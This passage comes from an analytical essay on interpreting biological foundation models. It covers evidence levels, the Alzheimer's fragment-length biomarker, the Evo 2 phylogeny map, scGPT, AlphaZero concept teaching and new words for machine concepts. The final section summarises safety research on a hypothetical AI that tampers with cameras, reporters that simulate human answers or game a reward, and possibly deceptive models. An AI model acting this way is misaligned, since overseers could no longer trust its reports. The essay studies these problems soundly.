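Here h is the activation at one position of the request, v is the feature's direction, n is the average size of the activations there, and α sets the strength. The layers after this point learn to write the feature's explanation. The researchers trained on up to 48,000 features that already had good explanations. Their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, wrote explanations that agreed with the existing ones for 56.1 percent of 1,000 new features that met a strict quality standard. When the researchers added several directions at once, the explanation combined their meanings.

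The method works because a language model's later layers already turn activations into words. ESM-2's later layers turn them into probabilities for 20 amino acids, so no part of it could be trained to write sentences. A protein model would need a language model to do the writing.

Meng and colleagues can transfer it between language models. They run the same text through both models, pair the activations at each word, and fit a matrix that converts one model's activations into the other's. This doesn't carry over easily to proteins. One could feed the letters GIIHRDLKPDN to both ESM-2 and a language model, but the language model may represent them as little more than an odd string of letters. The matrix would then have no representation of a kinase to convert ESM-2's activations into.

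The alternative is to train the connection on proteins whose functions people have already described. The language model in *RumiFold* learned to generate Gene Ontology terms from an internal representation of a protein, and its terms had an F1 of 0.781 on 300 validation proteins. This shows that the connection can work, but every answer is an existing Gene Ontology term. Training on free text would allow new combinations of words, but it still wouldn't provide an example of a correct explanation for something like the latch.

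### A test by date

The most direct test of whether a describer can go beyond the literature is to limit its knowledge to what was known at some date and score it on what biologists discover later. The Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA) has tested programs that predict protein functions this way since 2010. The organisers collect predictions for a large set of proteins, wait while laboratories publish new experiments, and then score the predictions on the proteins that have gained experimental annotations. In the fourth round, 148 methods competed on 46,205 proteins over five years, according to *On the state of protein function prediction*.

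Protein function predictions have clearly improved over the CAFA rounds, but they were weaker for proteins that already had some experimental annotations and later gained more. *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026) calls for methods that make better use of existing annotations to predict later ones. A describer has a similar task with a feature whose proteins biologists only partly understand.

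To test whether descriptions of features can go beyond the literature, researchers could take a describer with a known training cutoff, give it the databases as they stood on that date, and block its internet access. It would describe every feature in a dictionary, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The researchers would publish the descriptions and wait for new functions to be reported for the proteins that activate each feature. Judges who didn't know where a description came from would then decide whether it had predicted the new function.

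The same describer should also be tested on the proteins without the activations. If it did equally well, its success would be due to the language model's general knowledge of biology, not to the features.

The test could be run now with an old language model and an old copy of Swiss-Prot, though a failure might only mean that the old model was weak. Curators often record a function some time after its publication, and *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* measures this delay for each annotation. A function that entered the database in 2025 may therefore have been in a paper in the describer's training data, so the test should use the date of first publication.

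Most new annotations apply an existing term to another protein. A describer that predicted them correctly would show that it can retrieve and combine concepts ahead of the curators. To test whether it can introduce a new one, the judges would have to consider only terms created after the cutoff. They would have to compare the substance of each description with the term's later definition, because the describer couldn't have known the name. There would be fewer of these terms than new annotations. Tan and colleagues found 136 biological processes that had entered their collection of gene sets between October 2023 and January 2025, and some of those were probably old ideas with a new entry.

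Nobody appears to have run such a test on feature descriptions. *LAFA*, a newer framework for repeated assessments over time, also evaluates models that predict protein functions. Candido's account of TMEM65, whose transport of sodium and calcium fitted the similarities in the ESM Atlas, resembles a single item from such a test, but he chose it after the result was known.

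## How a signal found in a model becomes a biological finding

A correct description of a feature is a fact about a model, and it takes more evidence to establish a fact about cells or patients. The four views differ on how much more. People who hope to discover new biology are often satisfied if a feature points to a link that nobody expected and the link holds in new data. Those who think the models hold mostly correlations would want an experiment that changes something in a cell. It helps to sort the evidence into six levels:

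1. Researchers can decode a biological property from the model's activations.
2. A feature has a coherent biological interpretation.
3. The feature adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders.
4. Intervening on the feature changes what the model computes.
5. The result carries over to other data, models or species, or works as a tool without the model.
6. The result predicts a previously unknown biological fact, and an experiment planned in advance confirms it.

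A confounder is another factor that differs between the groups and could produce the same result, such as how long blood samples stood before processing.

Most named features in published work are at level 2. Evo 2's prophage feature has a coherent interpretation but does poorly at level 3, because the conventional tool geNomad finds prophages more accurately. *InterPLM*'s collagen features reached level 4, because turning them up changed ESM-2's predictions.

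The levels need not be reached in order. A blood test, for example, could reach level 5 before anyone had intervened on the model it came from. Passing the first four levels also does not guarantee a biological finding, because a feature for a contaminating sequence could pass them.

### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

The best-documented medical case is a collaboration between Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to brain diseases. They published it in January 2026 as *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

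When cells die, some of their DNA ends up in the blood as short fragments. Many fragments carry methyl groups, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA and these marks. It then built a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood, using data from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had been diagnosed with the disease, and the others were of similar age and sex. The classifier combined the activations for many fragments into one summary per region of the genome, then combined these summaries into one per person.

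The classifier worked well, but nobody knew which signals it relied on. Goodfire trained simple probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's length and methylation, but not its place in the genome. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients, which measure how strongly an output responds to small changes, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

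The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to the disease. But fragment length was already a familiar concept. DNA in the cell wraps around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between the spools, so fragments of about 167 letters are especially common. Cancer researchers already use changes in fragment length to look for tumours. So although the features suggested an unexpected role for fragment length, people could describe that role immediately.

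To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions. This gave 2,478 candidate measures, far too many for 81 people. The researchers ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept only the measures selected in at least 90 of them. They used the remaining 11 in a logistic regression, a standard formula that combines weighted measures into a probability.

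They tested this classifier on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed in age and in how doctors made the diagnosis. The score is AUROC, another name for AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Measures in the classifier | AUROC on the 25 people | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
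| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals are very wide. If the results for length and methylation were independent, the difference of 0.23 would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Goodfire tested both classifiers on the same people, so a paired comparison would be more informative. The gain from 0.78 to 0.84 is even less certain. With 100 patients and 100 healthy people, an AUROC of 0.78 would have an interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.84, which is narrow enough to tell a useful signal from a weak one.

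The researchers also applied their final classifier to people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). This suggests the classifier doesn't respond to brain disease in general, although one that had learned some peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples would also have failed on the Parkinson's data.

On the six-level scale, the case has strong evidence at levels 1 and 2 and some at level 3. At level 5, it has a working tool and one small independent test. Level 4 is less secure because gradients only estimate what an intervention would do. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions that the team also removed the dominant signals to look for weaker ones, but gives no results.

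### Does the fragment-length signal hold up?

Goodfire acknowledges that the main weakness of interpretability is that it can show what drives a model's predictions but not why. Fragment length might predict the disease because it reflects the disease itself or because it correlates with a confounder.

Many confounders are possible. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, review the evidence that the type of blood tube and the delay before processing both change the measured fragment lengths. In healthy people, the share of short fragments in the blood had risen thirty minutes after a meal, and after two hours the trend had reversed. If patients tended to give blood after breakfast and healthy volunteers came in fasting, a classifier could separate the groups by whether they had eaten. The test on a second cohort makes this less likely,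 since the same imbalance would have to occur there too.

A signal may also reflect general ill health. Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, studied 1,576 people and found changes in fragmentation across a range of illnesses. In a separate group of 231 people, fragmentation patterns also predicted survival. However, their classifier for liver disease had only a limited response to other diseases, so a pattern can be fairly specific even though many illnesses affect fragments.

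The link to Alzheimer's disease was also less new than Goodfire thought. The review by Liu and colleagues cites a 2020 conference abstract in which Santamaria and colleagues compared patients with healthy older people. The two groups had similar total amounts of DNA in the blood, but the patients had significantly less at two of the usual fragment lengths, about 166 and 500 letters. Santamaria and colleagues measured the fragments directly, without a foundation model. The nine features still gave Prima Mente a reason to study length before other signals, but a researcher who knew of the abstract would have had the same reason.

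Other studies have looked for the effect with mixed results. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 letters, not a significant difference. This is compatible with the classifier's result, because the classifier ranked each person's regions against one another and could find a difference in particular regions even if the overall median stayed the same. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* used fragmentation patterns across the whole genome to detect Alzheimer's disease in a group of 645 ageing people. This is the best outside support for a link, but the study didn't test Goodfire's 11 measures.

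The fragment-length explanation has yet to be tested directly. Goodfire describes the biomarkers as "currently undergoing experimental validation", with a publication to follow. GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, reports that Pleiades is also part of SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. A good result there would show that the full model is useful in clinics, but it wouldn't settle whether fragment length is the reason, because the model also uses methylation data. To settle that, the researchers would have to fix the 11 measures and their weights in advance and apply them to new patients whose blood samples had all been handled in the same way.

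### The tree of life in Evo 2

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* is a different kind of case because it looks for something biologists already knew. It examines whether the DNA model represents how closely species are related, using an evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 bacterial species from the Genome Taxonomy Database. The distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them, which reflects how many mutations separate them in 120 shared genes.

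Closely related species have nearly identical versions of many genes, so a model would give those genes similar activations even if it represented nothing about ancestry. To avoid this, the researchers randomly sampled 4,000-letter stretches covering about 5 percent of each genome. They ran the stretches through Evo 2 and averaged the layer 24 activations over the second half of each stretch, where the model had enough preceding DNA to identify the sequence. This gave one list of numbers per species.

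They then compared distances between these lists with distances in the tree in two ways. The first treats the species as points on a curved surface. It links each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measures the distance between two species as the shortest route along the links, much like measuring the distance between two cities along the Earth's surface rather than through it. These distances rose with distance in the tree, except for the very largest, which nearly all involved one unusual order of bacteria.

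The second method learns a flat map with ten dimensions:

```
z = W (x − b)
predicted distance = β × arccos( cos(z₁, z₂) )
loss = (predicted distance − tree distance)² + α × ‖x̂ − x‖²
```

Here x is a species' list of numbers and z is its position on the map. The predicted distance between two species depends on the angle between their positions. If z₁ is (1, 0) and z₂ is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is about 0.93 radians, so with β = 2 the predicted distance is about 1.85. Training adjusts W, b and β until these predictions fit the tree. The last term keeps the map from discarding too much of the original list.

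Predicted and actual distances had a correlation of 0.98 on the species used for training. The correlation was about 0.9 on whole branches of the tree that Goodfire held out, and this second figure is the better measure of what the map had learned. The ten dimensions accounted for about 70 percent of the variation between species, so relatedness, or something correlated with it, makes up a large part of what Evo 2 represents about a genome.

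### A weaker reproduction and a simpler explanation

In *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), Jake Yukich and a partner tried to repeat the work in four and a half days with a single GPU. They used 2,458 species and the same layer, and found the same kind of pattern but much weaker correlations.

| Distance compared with the tree | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the original lists (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
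| Shortest route along the links | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Flat map with ten dimensions | 0.98 | 0.504 |

They suggest that their choice of species may explain the difference, since they took the species from three chunks of Evo 2's training data without trying to cover the tree evenly. They also had to guess several settings that Goodfire had not published. Their third explanation, that Goodfire's 0.98 came from held-out branches and their own 0.504 from training species, is wrong because both figures are for training species.

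The reproduction's map has about 41,000 adjustable numbers for 2,458 species, so it should fit the species it was trained on well. Its poor fit suggests noisy data or a problem in training more than the absence of a pattern. The write-up mentions five samples per genome. If each is a stretch of 4,000 letters, together they would cover only about half a percent of a typical bacterial genome, and the averages would be much noisier than Goodfire's. The reproduction therefore doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that the high correlations depend on details that outsiders could not recover.

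A more basic objection is that Evo 2 might track the overall composition of a genome instead of its ancestry. Suppose G and C make up 40 percent of the letters in one species, 42 percent in a close relative, and 65 percent in a distant one. Random stretches from the three genomes will have roughly these proportions even if they contain different genes. Averaging over many random stretches therefore removes the similarity between particular genes but preserves the similarity in composition. A model that tracked only composition would still put the two close relatives near each other.

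Goodfire's own results support this explanation. The researchers counted how often each combination of up to four letters occurs in a genome and trained a standard program to predict a species' position on the map from these counts. The predictions correlated at about 0.9 with the actual positions. Goodfire compares these patterns of letter use to an author's style, and notes that they partly reflect real pressures on a species, such as how fast it grows. The correlation with the tree still holds, but the model has probably learned patterns that related species share rather than their history of descent.

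Researchers could separate the effects of ancestry and DNA composition by looking at distant relatives that independently evolved similar composition. If Evo 2 places these relatives together, it is tracking composition. Researchers could also train the same ten-dimensional map on DNA letter counts alone. If that map predicted held-out branches about as well as the one trained on Evo 2's activations, the activations would add nothing beyond a simple baseline, and the result would fail at level 3.

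The tree of life is clearly at level 1 and arguably at level 2. Nobody has yet intervened on the map to see whether Evo 2 uses it. It also can't serve as an example of discovery, because the researchers trained the map on distances from the finished tree, which someone looking for an unknown pattern wouldn't have. The case still matters for the search for unlabelled biology, because Goodfire argues that sparse autoencoders capture curved surfaces like this one badly. A dictionary could therefore miss an important quantity that the model represents quite clearly.

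### An algorithm copied out of scGPT

Researchers can also test what a model has learned by extracting part of it and checking whether that part is useful on its own. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, did this for blood cell development, in which stem cells gradually become red cells, T cells and other mature types. A team of AI agents first used preset thresholds to test dozens of ideas about what scGPT might represent. Blood development was the first to pass, and Kendiukhov then studied it himself.

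The algorithm has three stages. The first uses unchanged copies of matrices from scGPT's attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information across genes. It multiplies a cell's expression of 1,200 genes by matrices from the early, middle and late layers, and records how the result changes from one block of layers to the next. The second stage compresses these changes to ten numbers, using the same kind of loss as the tree-of-life map, but with the number of developmental steps between two cell types as the target distance. The third stage is a small readout for a particular task, such as telling two types of T cell apart.

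Kendiukhov tested the algorithm on cells from people who were not in the training data. When it ordered cells by how far they had developed, the correlation with the known order, ignoring direction, was 0.439, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, a standard tool. The algorithm was also best at separating two kinds of T cell (AUROC 0.867) and at telling monocytes from macrophages (0.951), but a simple linear method scored nearly as well (0.842 and 0.944). Palantir did better on some other classification scores.

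The paper's p-values, all below one in a million, overstate how certain the advantage in ordering cells is. The 88 test splits reuse the same 15 donors, which Kendiukhov acknowledges. The paired tests also seem to use correlations that depend on the direction of the ordering. Palantir trails by 0.293 in those tests, but by only 0.108 in the two figures above. The direction of such an ordering is arbitrary, so the smaller gap is the fairer comparison.

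The algorithm's matrices are copied from scGPT, but its second stage learned from a list of cell stages that biologists had compiled. To test how much scGPT contributes, Kendiukhov also trained a small network directly on gene expression. This network was better than the algorithm at identifying developmental stages (0.504 against 0.468) but worse at separating the two kinds of T cell (0.828 against 0.856). scGPT's matrices therefore seem to help on some tasks but not all. A stricter control would put matrices from an untrained scGPT through the same three stages.

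The result held in two outside collections of cells but not in a third, from lung tissue, where predictions for held-out branches of development were close to useless (a correlation of 0.058). Despite that failure, this is decent evidence at level 5.

The extracted version is also easier to study than scGPT. One of the model's 96 attention units matched the full algorithm on eight classification tests. Kendiukhov broke that unit's matrix into 64 simpler parts and removed them one at a time. Four parts accounted for 66 percent of the total damage, and they corresponded to familiar groups of genes, such as those that distinguish B cells from T cells. When he kept only those four, accuracy at identifying the main branches fell from 0.820 to 0.572.

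All of this is known biology, so the algorithm isn't a discovery. It is useful here because other laboratories can test it on new cells without trusting a feature's label or even running scGPT. Similarly, if a researcher turned the feature for the invented latch into a short search pattern, biologists could look for latches in new genomes and study them with ordinary methods, without needing to know how ESM-2 represents them.

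### Confirmation in a laboratory

No published case seems to have reached level 6 by late 2026. At that level, a learned feature suggests an unknown biological fact, and a laboratory then sets out to test it and confirms it.

Several results come close. Laboratory work supported what the ESM Atlas had suggested about TMEM65, but Candido presented the match after the result was known. Kendiukhov compared features with real gene-silencing experiments, mostly without success, but other researchers had already done those experiments for other purposes. The missing Nudix annotation was already in another database.

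The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that interpreting these models won't lead to discoveries. Most of this work is less than two years old, experiments are slow, and few groups that train autoencoders also run a laboratory. Still, some hypotheses have been specific enough to test for a while. For instance, testing the suggested link between ATP binding and failed production in CHO cells requires only ordinary laboratory methods.

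Confirming a prediction would not show that the feature was needed to make it. In the Alzheimer's case, for example, researchers had already found a difference in fragment length by direct measurement. A fair comparison would give a laboratory a list of hypotheses, some from features and some from conventional analysis of the same data, without revealing which were which.

Such a comparison would need to be fairly large. Suppose the laboratory tested 20 hypotheses from each source and confirmed 6 from features and 2 from conventional analysis. If the two sources were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 23 percent of the time. With 60 hypotheses from each source and the same success rates (18 confirmed against 6), that probability would be well under 2 percent. Few laboratories could afford 120 such experiments in living cells, so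 the first comparisons will probably involve properties that are cheap to measure in bulk, such as whether a mutated protein still folds or binds its target.

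## Whether people can learn, or need, concepts only a model has

Current biology limits what people can explain, but that limit moves as biologists learn more. A more serious problem would arise if a model used concepts that no biologist could grasp, even with better databases and more experiments. Researchers would then have to decide whether they could do without an explanation. The best direct evidence on what people can learn from a model comes from chess, where programs have long been stronger than any human player.

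### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its activations, as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack.

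They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one from the same tree, then searched for a direction on which the preferred one scored at least as high at every step:

```
minimise     |v_1| + |v_2| + … + |v_n|
subject to   v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t   for every step t
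```

Here v is the direction, and z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations after t moves of the preferred and worse continuations. The first line favours directions that involve few neurons. A usable version must also exclude v = 0, which meets every constraint trivially. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The preferred continuation gives (2, 1) and then (3, 1), while the worse one gives (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) scores 2 and 3 on the preferred continuation and 1 and 1 on the worse one, so it qualifies. The direction (0, 1) scores 1 and 1 on the preferred continuation and 1 and 2 on the worse one, so it fails at the second step. Nobody has to name a concept, because AlphaZero's ranking of the two continuations replaces human labels.

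Many directions found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position, so the researchers filtered them heavily. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training.

The researchers then tested whether another network could learn each concept. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. This requirement removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. The student learned a concept faster from positions illustrating it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so it had gained more than general playing strength.

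To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if the error was always smaller using AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1 percent, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts would survive both filters. The test measures what appears in games, but strong players may know an idea and avoid it because it seems too risky.

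### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

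| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

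It is less clear that the players learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted them to look for more counterintuitive moves, although players at this level do that anyway. Unlike the experiment with networks, the experiment with people had no comparison group trained on random positions. If half of the gain came from such prompting, a comparison group would have scored 36 percent instead of 47. Reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 310 puzzles per group, about six times as many as the grandmasters solved in the final round. The researchers call their result a proof of concept, which seems right.

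One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles on it beforehand and two of four afterwards.

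Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so the new part was how AlphaZero combined them. The researchers found it hard to state exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common, so the experts seem to have learned something from examples that nobody had put into words. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from a protein model. But these concepts had already passed a test of whether a network could learn them from examples, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can learn concepts that fail it.

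Models may have many concepts that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy from its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent from its deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people don't have, but they may also have discarded information that the network no longer needed.

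### Why biology is harder than chess

AlphaZero's playing strength was good evidence that it had learned something human players hadn't. ESM-2 is better than people at predicting hidden amino acids, but that doesn't show that its features include useful concepts biologists lack. A strong engine can check any chess move within seconds, whereas finding out what the invented latch does in a cell might take months of laboratory work. The researchers could compare AlphaZero with a large record of human games, while annotation databases are a patchy record of what biologists know.

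Part of the chess experiment would still work with proteins. Biologists could guess which of several new proteins activate an unlabelled feature, study examples with the activations marked, and then guess again for other proteins. A comparison group would study examples of a different feature. The biologists could also change one amino acid at a time and see whether the feature stayed active. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess, where players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies.

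Scoring the guesses would be quick, because it only requires running the model. But correct guesses wouldn't show that the feature corresponds to anything in a cell. This is hardly a problem in chess, because a move that AlphaZero prefers is usually a good move.

### New words for machine concepts

A biologist who had learned a feature from examples would still need a way to talk about it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such concepts. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, even where those concepts seem to match, so using an existing word hides the difference. For example, researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the neuron might not track exactly what people mean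 by sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words may work instead of a new word, but a paragraph is awkward to use inside a sentence. For example, a language without the word "house" would have trouble forming "houseboat". They also think a useful word must be general enough to apply in many situations, specific enough to be informative, and close enough to what people already know that they can learn it.

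To test the idea, they added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word. Each training example paired a response that fitted the word's intended meaning with one that didn't.

Two of the three experiments taught Gemma a new word for a human concept. The first word meant "make sure the response has the requested length". The test asked for responses of at least 400 or 600 words, which Gemma never produced without the new word but produced much more often with it. The second word meant "give a varied answer", which the researchers tested by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 tries 69 percent of the time. Without the new word, Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7 and had only about a 20 percent chance of finding the number within 100 tries. The word raised its chances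 considerably.

Only the third experiment went from the model to people, the direction that matters for biology. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a new word to stand for the ones it rated highly. They then used the word in place of "good" in requests for an "extremely good" or "extremely not good" answer. Gemma gave the responses average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively, and in response to one "extremely not good" request, it refused to give a tiramisu recipe. So the word worked in a phrase that Gemma had not seen in training. But people already understand refusals and enthusiastic prose, and nobody tested whether the word taught them anything new.

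In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma to explain its new words. For a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers then asked for "a lack answer" in ordinary English, Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but make little sense to people.

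Some of the odd synonyms may simply be left over from the new words' starting values. The word for short answers started with the same numbers as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". Longer descriptions worked much better than single synonyms. On average, replacing the new word with the description produced 83 percent of the change seen in the training examples, compared with 92 percent for the word itself and 25 percent for the most common synonym.

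Machine-only synonyms could make automated interpretation unreliable. If the model that describes a feature and the model that scores the description both treated "lack" as meaning "brief", the description could score well and still mislead a biologist. To detect this, people would have to make some of the scoring model's predictions themselves.

A word for the latch would have to apply to latches in many unrelated proteins. Two biologists who had learned it from examples should mostly agree on where latches occur in new proteins. It should also combine with existing terms, so that "a latch beside a zinc-binding site" refers to places where both features are active. ESM-2 has no vocabulary that the word could be added to, so biologists would have to increase the feature's activation, or insert a latch into a sequence, and check whether the model's predictions changed as they expected.

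Biologists already use placeholders of this kind for domains of unknown function, which lets different laboratories collect evidence about the same domain. So in biology, lacking a word is probably a smaller obstacle than lacking evidence about what it would refer to.

### Whether prediction is enough

Adam Green of Markov Bio argued in a 2022 essay that biomedicine should stop insisting on explanations that people can understand. Its purpose is to control biological systems, for example by moving a patient from a diseased state to a healthy one. To choose a treatment, researchers need a model that takes the current state and a possible action and predicts the next state:

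```
f : state × action → next state
```

This formula doesn't require a person to understand how f works. Green thinks biologists have added this requirement out of habit, and that it makes their models worse. Even a perfect map of every molecule in a cell wouldn't be enough to work out how to control the cell, because simulating it would take far too much computation and the map would be at the wrong level of detail.

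Green supports this with the history of AI. Programs built on human knowledge of chess, language or driving did well at first. General methods with more data and computation then overtook them in chess and language, and he expects the same in driving. He also points to medicine's slow progress despite much better knowledge of mechanisms. The number of new drugs per dollar of research halved about every nine years for six or seven decades, before levelling off recently.

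Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. According to Semafor, some drugs now close to reaching the market came from brute-force analysis of large datasets instead of hypotheses. Features of protein models can also be useful without explanations. For example, the enzyme classifier of Hu, Cheng and colleagues didn't use the feature descriptions.

If Green is right, it matters much less whether anyone can name an unlabelled feature. *The new era of predictive biology*, in The Biologist, takes the milder position that prediction is the core task of a biological study, but expects understanding to follow from it.

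Green's argument also avoids the objection that correlations alone are a poor guide to drugs, because he wants a model that predicts the effects of interventions, including whether blocking one gene affects another. The difficulty is getting enough data on interventions in people.

Green himself considers this the main bottleneck. Most experiments use mice or cultured cells, and only part of what a model learns from them applies to people. In one of his examples, a model would need about a billion data points from mice to learn what it could from a million from people. He admits his math may be wrong, but the general point is plausible. It also weakens his case against understanding. If a model must extrapolate from mice to people, someone has to judge whether its predictions still hold, which is much easier when the reason for a prediction is stated. For example, if a model recommended a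 drug because it blocks an enzyme that mice have and people don't, a biologist who knew the reason could reject the drug at once.

A good track record doesn't fully replace knowing a model's reasons. If a model predicted that 300 drugs were safe and was right every time, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). Even that limit holds only for drugs like the ones already tested, and people who can't state the model's reasons can't easily tell when a new case differs in a way that matters. Adams et al. noticed that a feature that predicted disordered regions was really responding to the beginning of the protein chain. Accurate predictions on ordinary proteins might not have revealed this.

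How much people need to understand therefore depends on how quickly and cheaply they can check the predictions. They need to understand very little to choose which of 1,000 enzyme variants to test, because the laboratory will soon measure the result. They need to understand much more to rely on a prediction about a drug's side effects over twenty years.

### Translations that fail where it matters

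*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) discusses concept mismatch, a gap between the concepts people and AI models use. An interpreter who lacks the model's concept may translate it into a familiar one that usually fits. The explanation will then be wrong in some cases, and a wrong explanation can be worse than none because people who believe it may not ask for more tests.

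The translation can do very well in testing and still fail in use. Suppose that 95 percent of natural proteins with a latch also bind copper, and biologists have labelled the latch feature "copper-binding". A company wants new copper-binding proteins, so it designs sequences that activate the feature as strongly as possible. This adds latches, but nothing in the design process preserves the copper-binding sites. Perhaps only 30 percent of the designed proteins bind copper. Testing the label on natural proteins would not have revealed this problem, because nearly all of those with latches also bind copper.

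*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a more general version of this problem. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planning program searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine even when it isn't. The problem is how to get the model to report tampering that it may represent internally.

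One approach is to train a "reporter", a second network that reads the model's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. But people can only train it on cases where they think they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do well on those cases. One is a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, and the other is a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the recordings. Their answers differ only when people are fooled.

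Training methods that seem to favour the direct translator can fail subtly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend more strongly on the model's activations. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the activations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the recordings, then describing that situation. Its answers would change with the activations without translating them. This strategy could also be easier to learn than a real translation.

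The center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A describer of protein features has a similar task, and a familiar concept may fit all the examples researchers can check, as "sugar-holding site" did for the latch feature. In both cases, the difficulty can arise without any intent to deceive. A describer could give the familiar answer because its training and scoring never penalised it.

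Having the model teach its concepts to people might not solve this either. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want language models to explain themselves in conversation and adapt to what each person knows. They hope this will stop human understanding from falling further behind, but accept that it works poorly for models that might be deceptive. Even a cooperative model could mislead people if its training rewarded it for making them feel that they understood, because they would often be most satisfied by a translation into familiar concepts.

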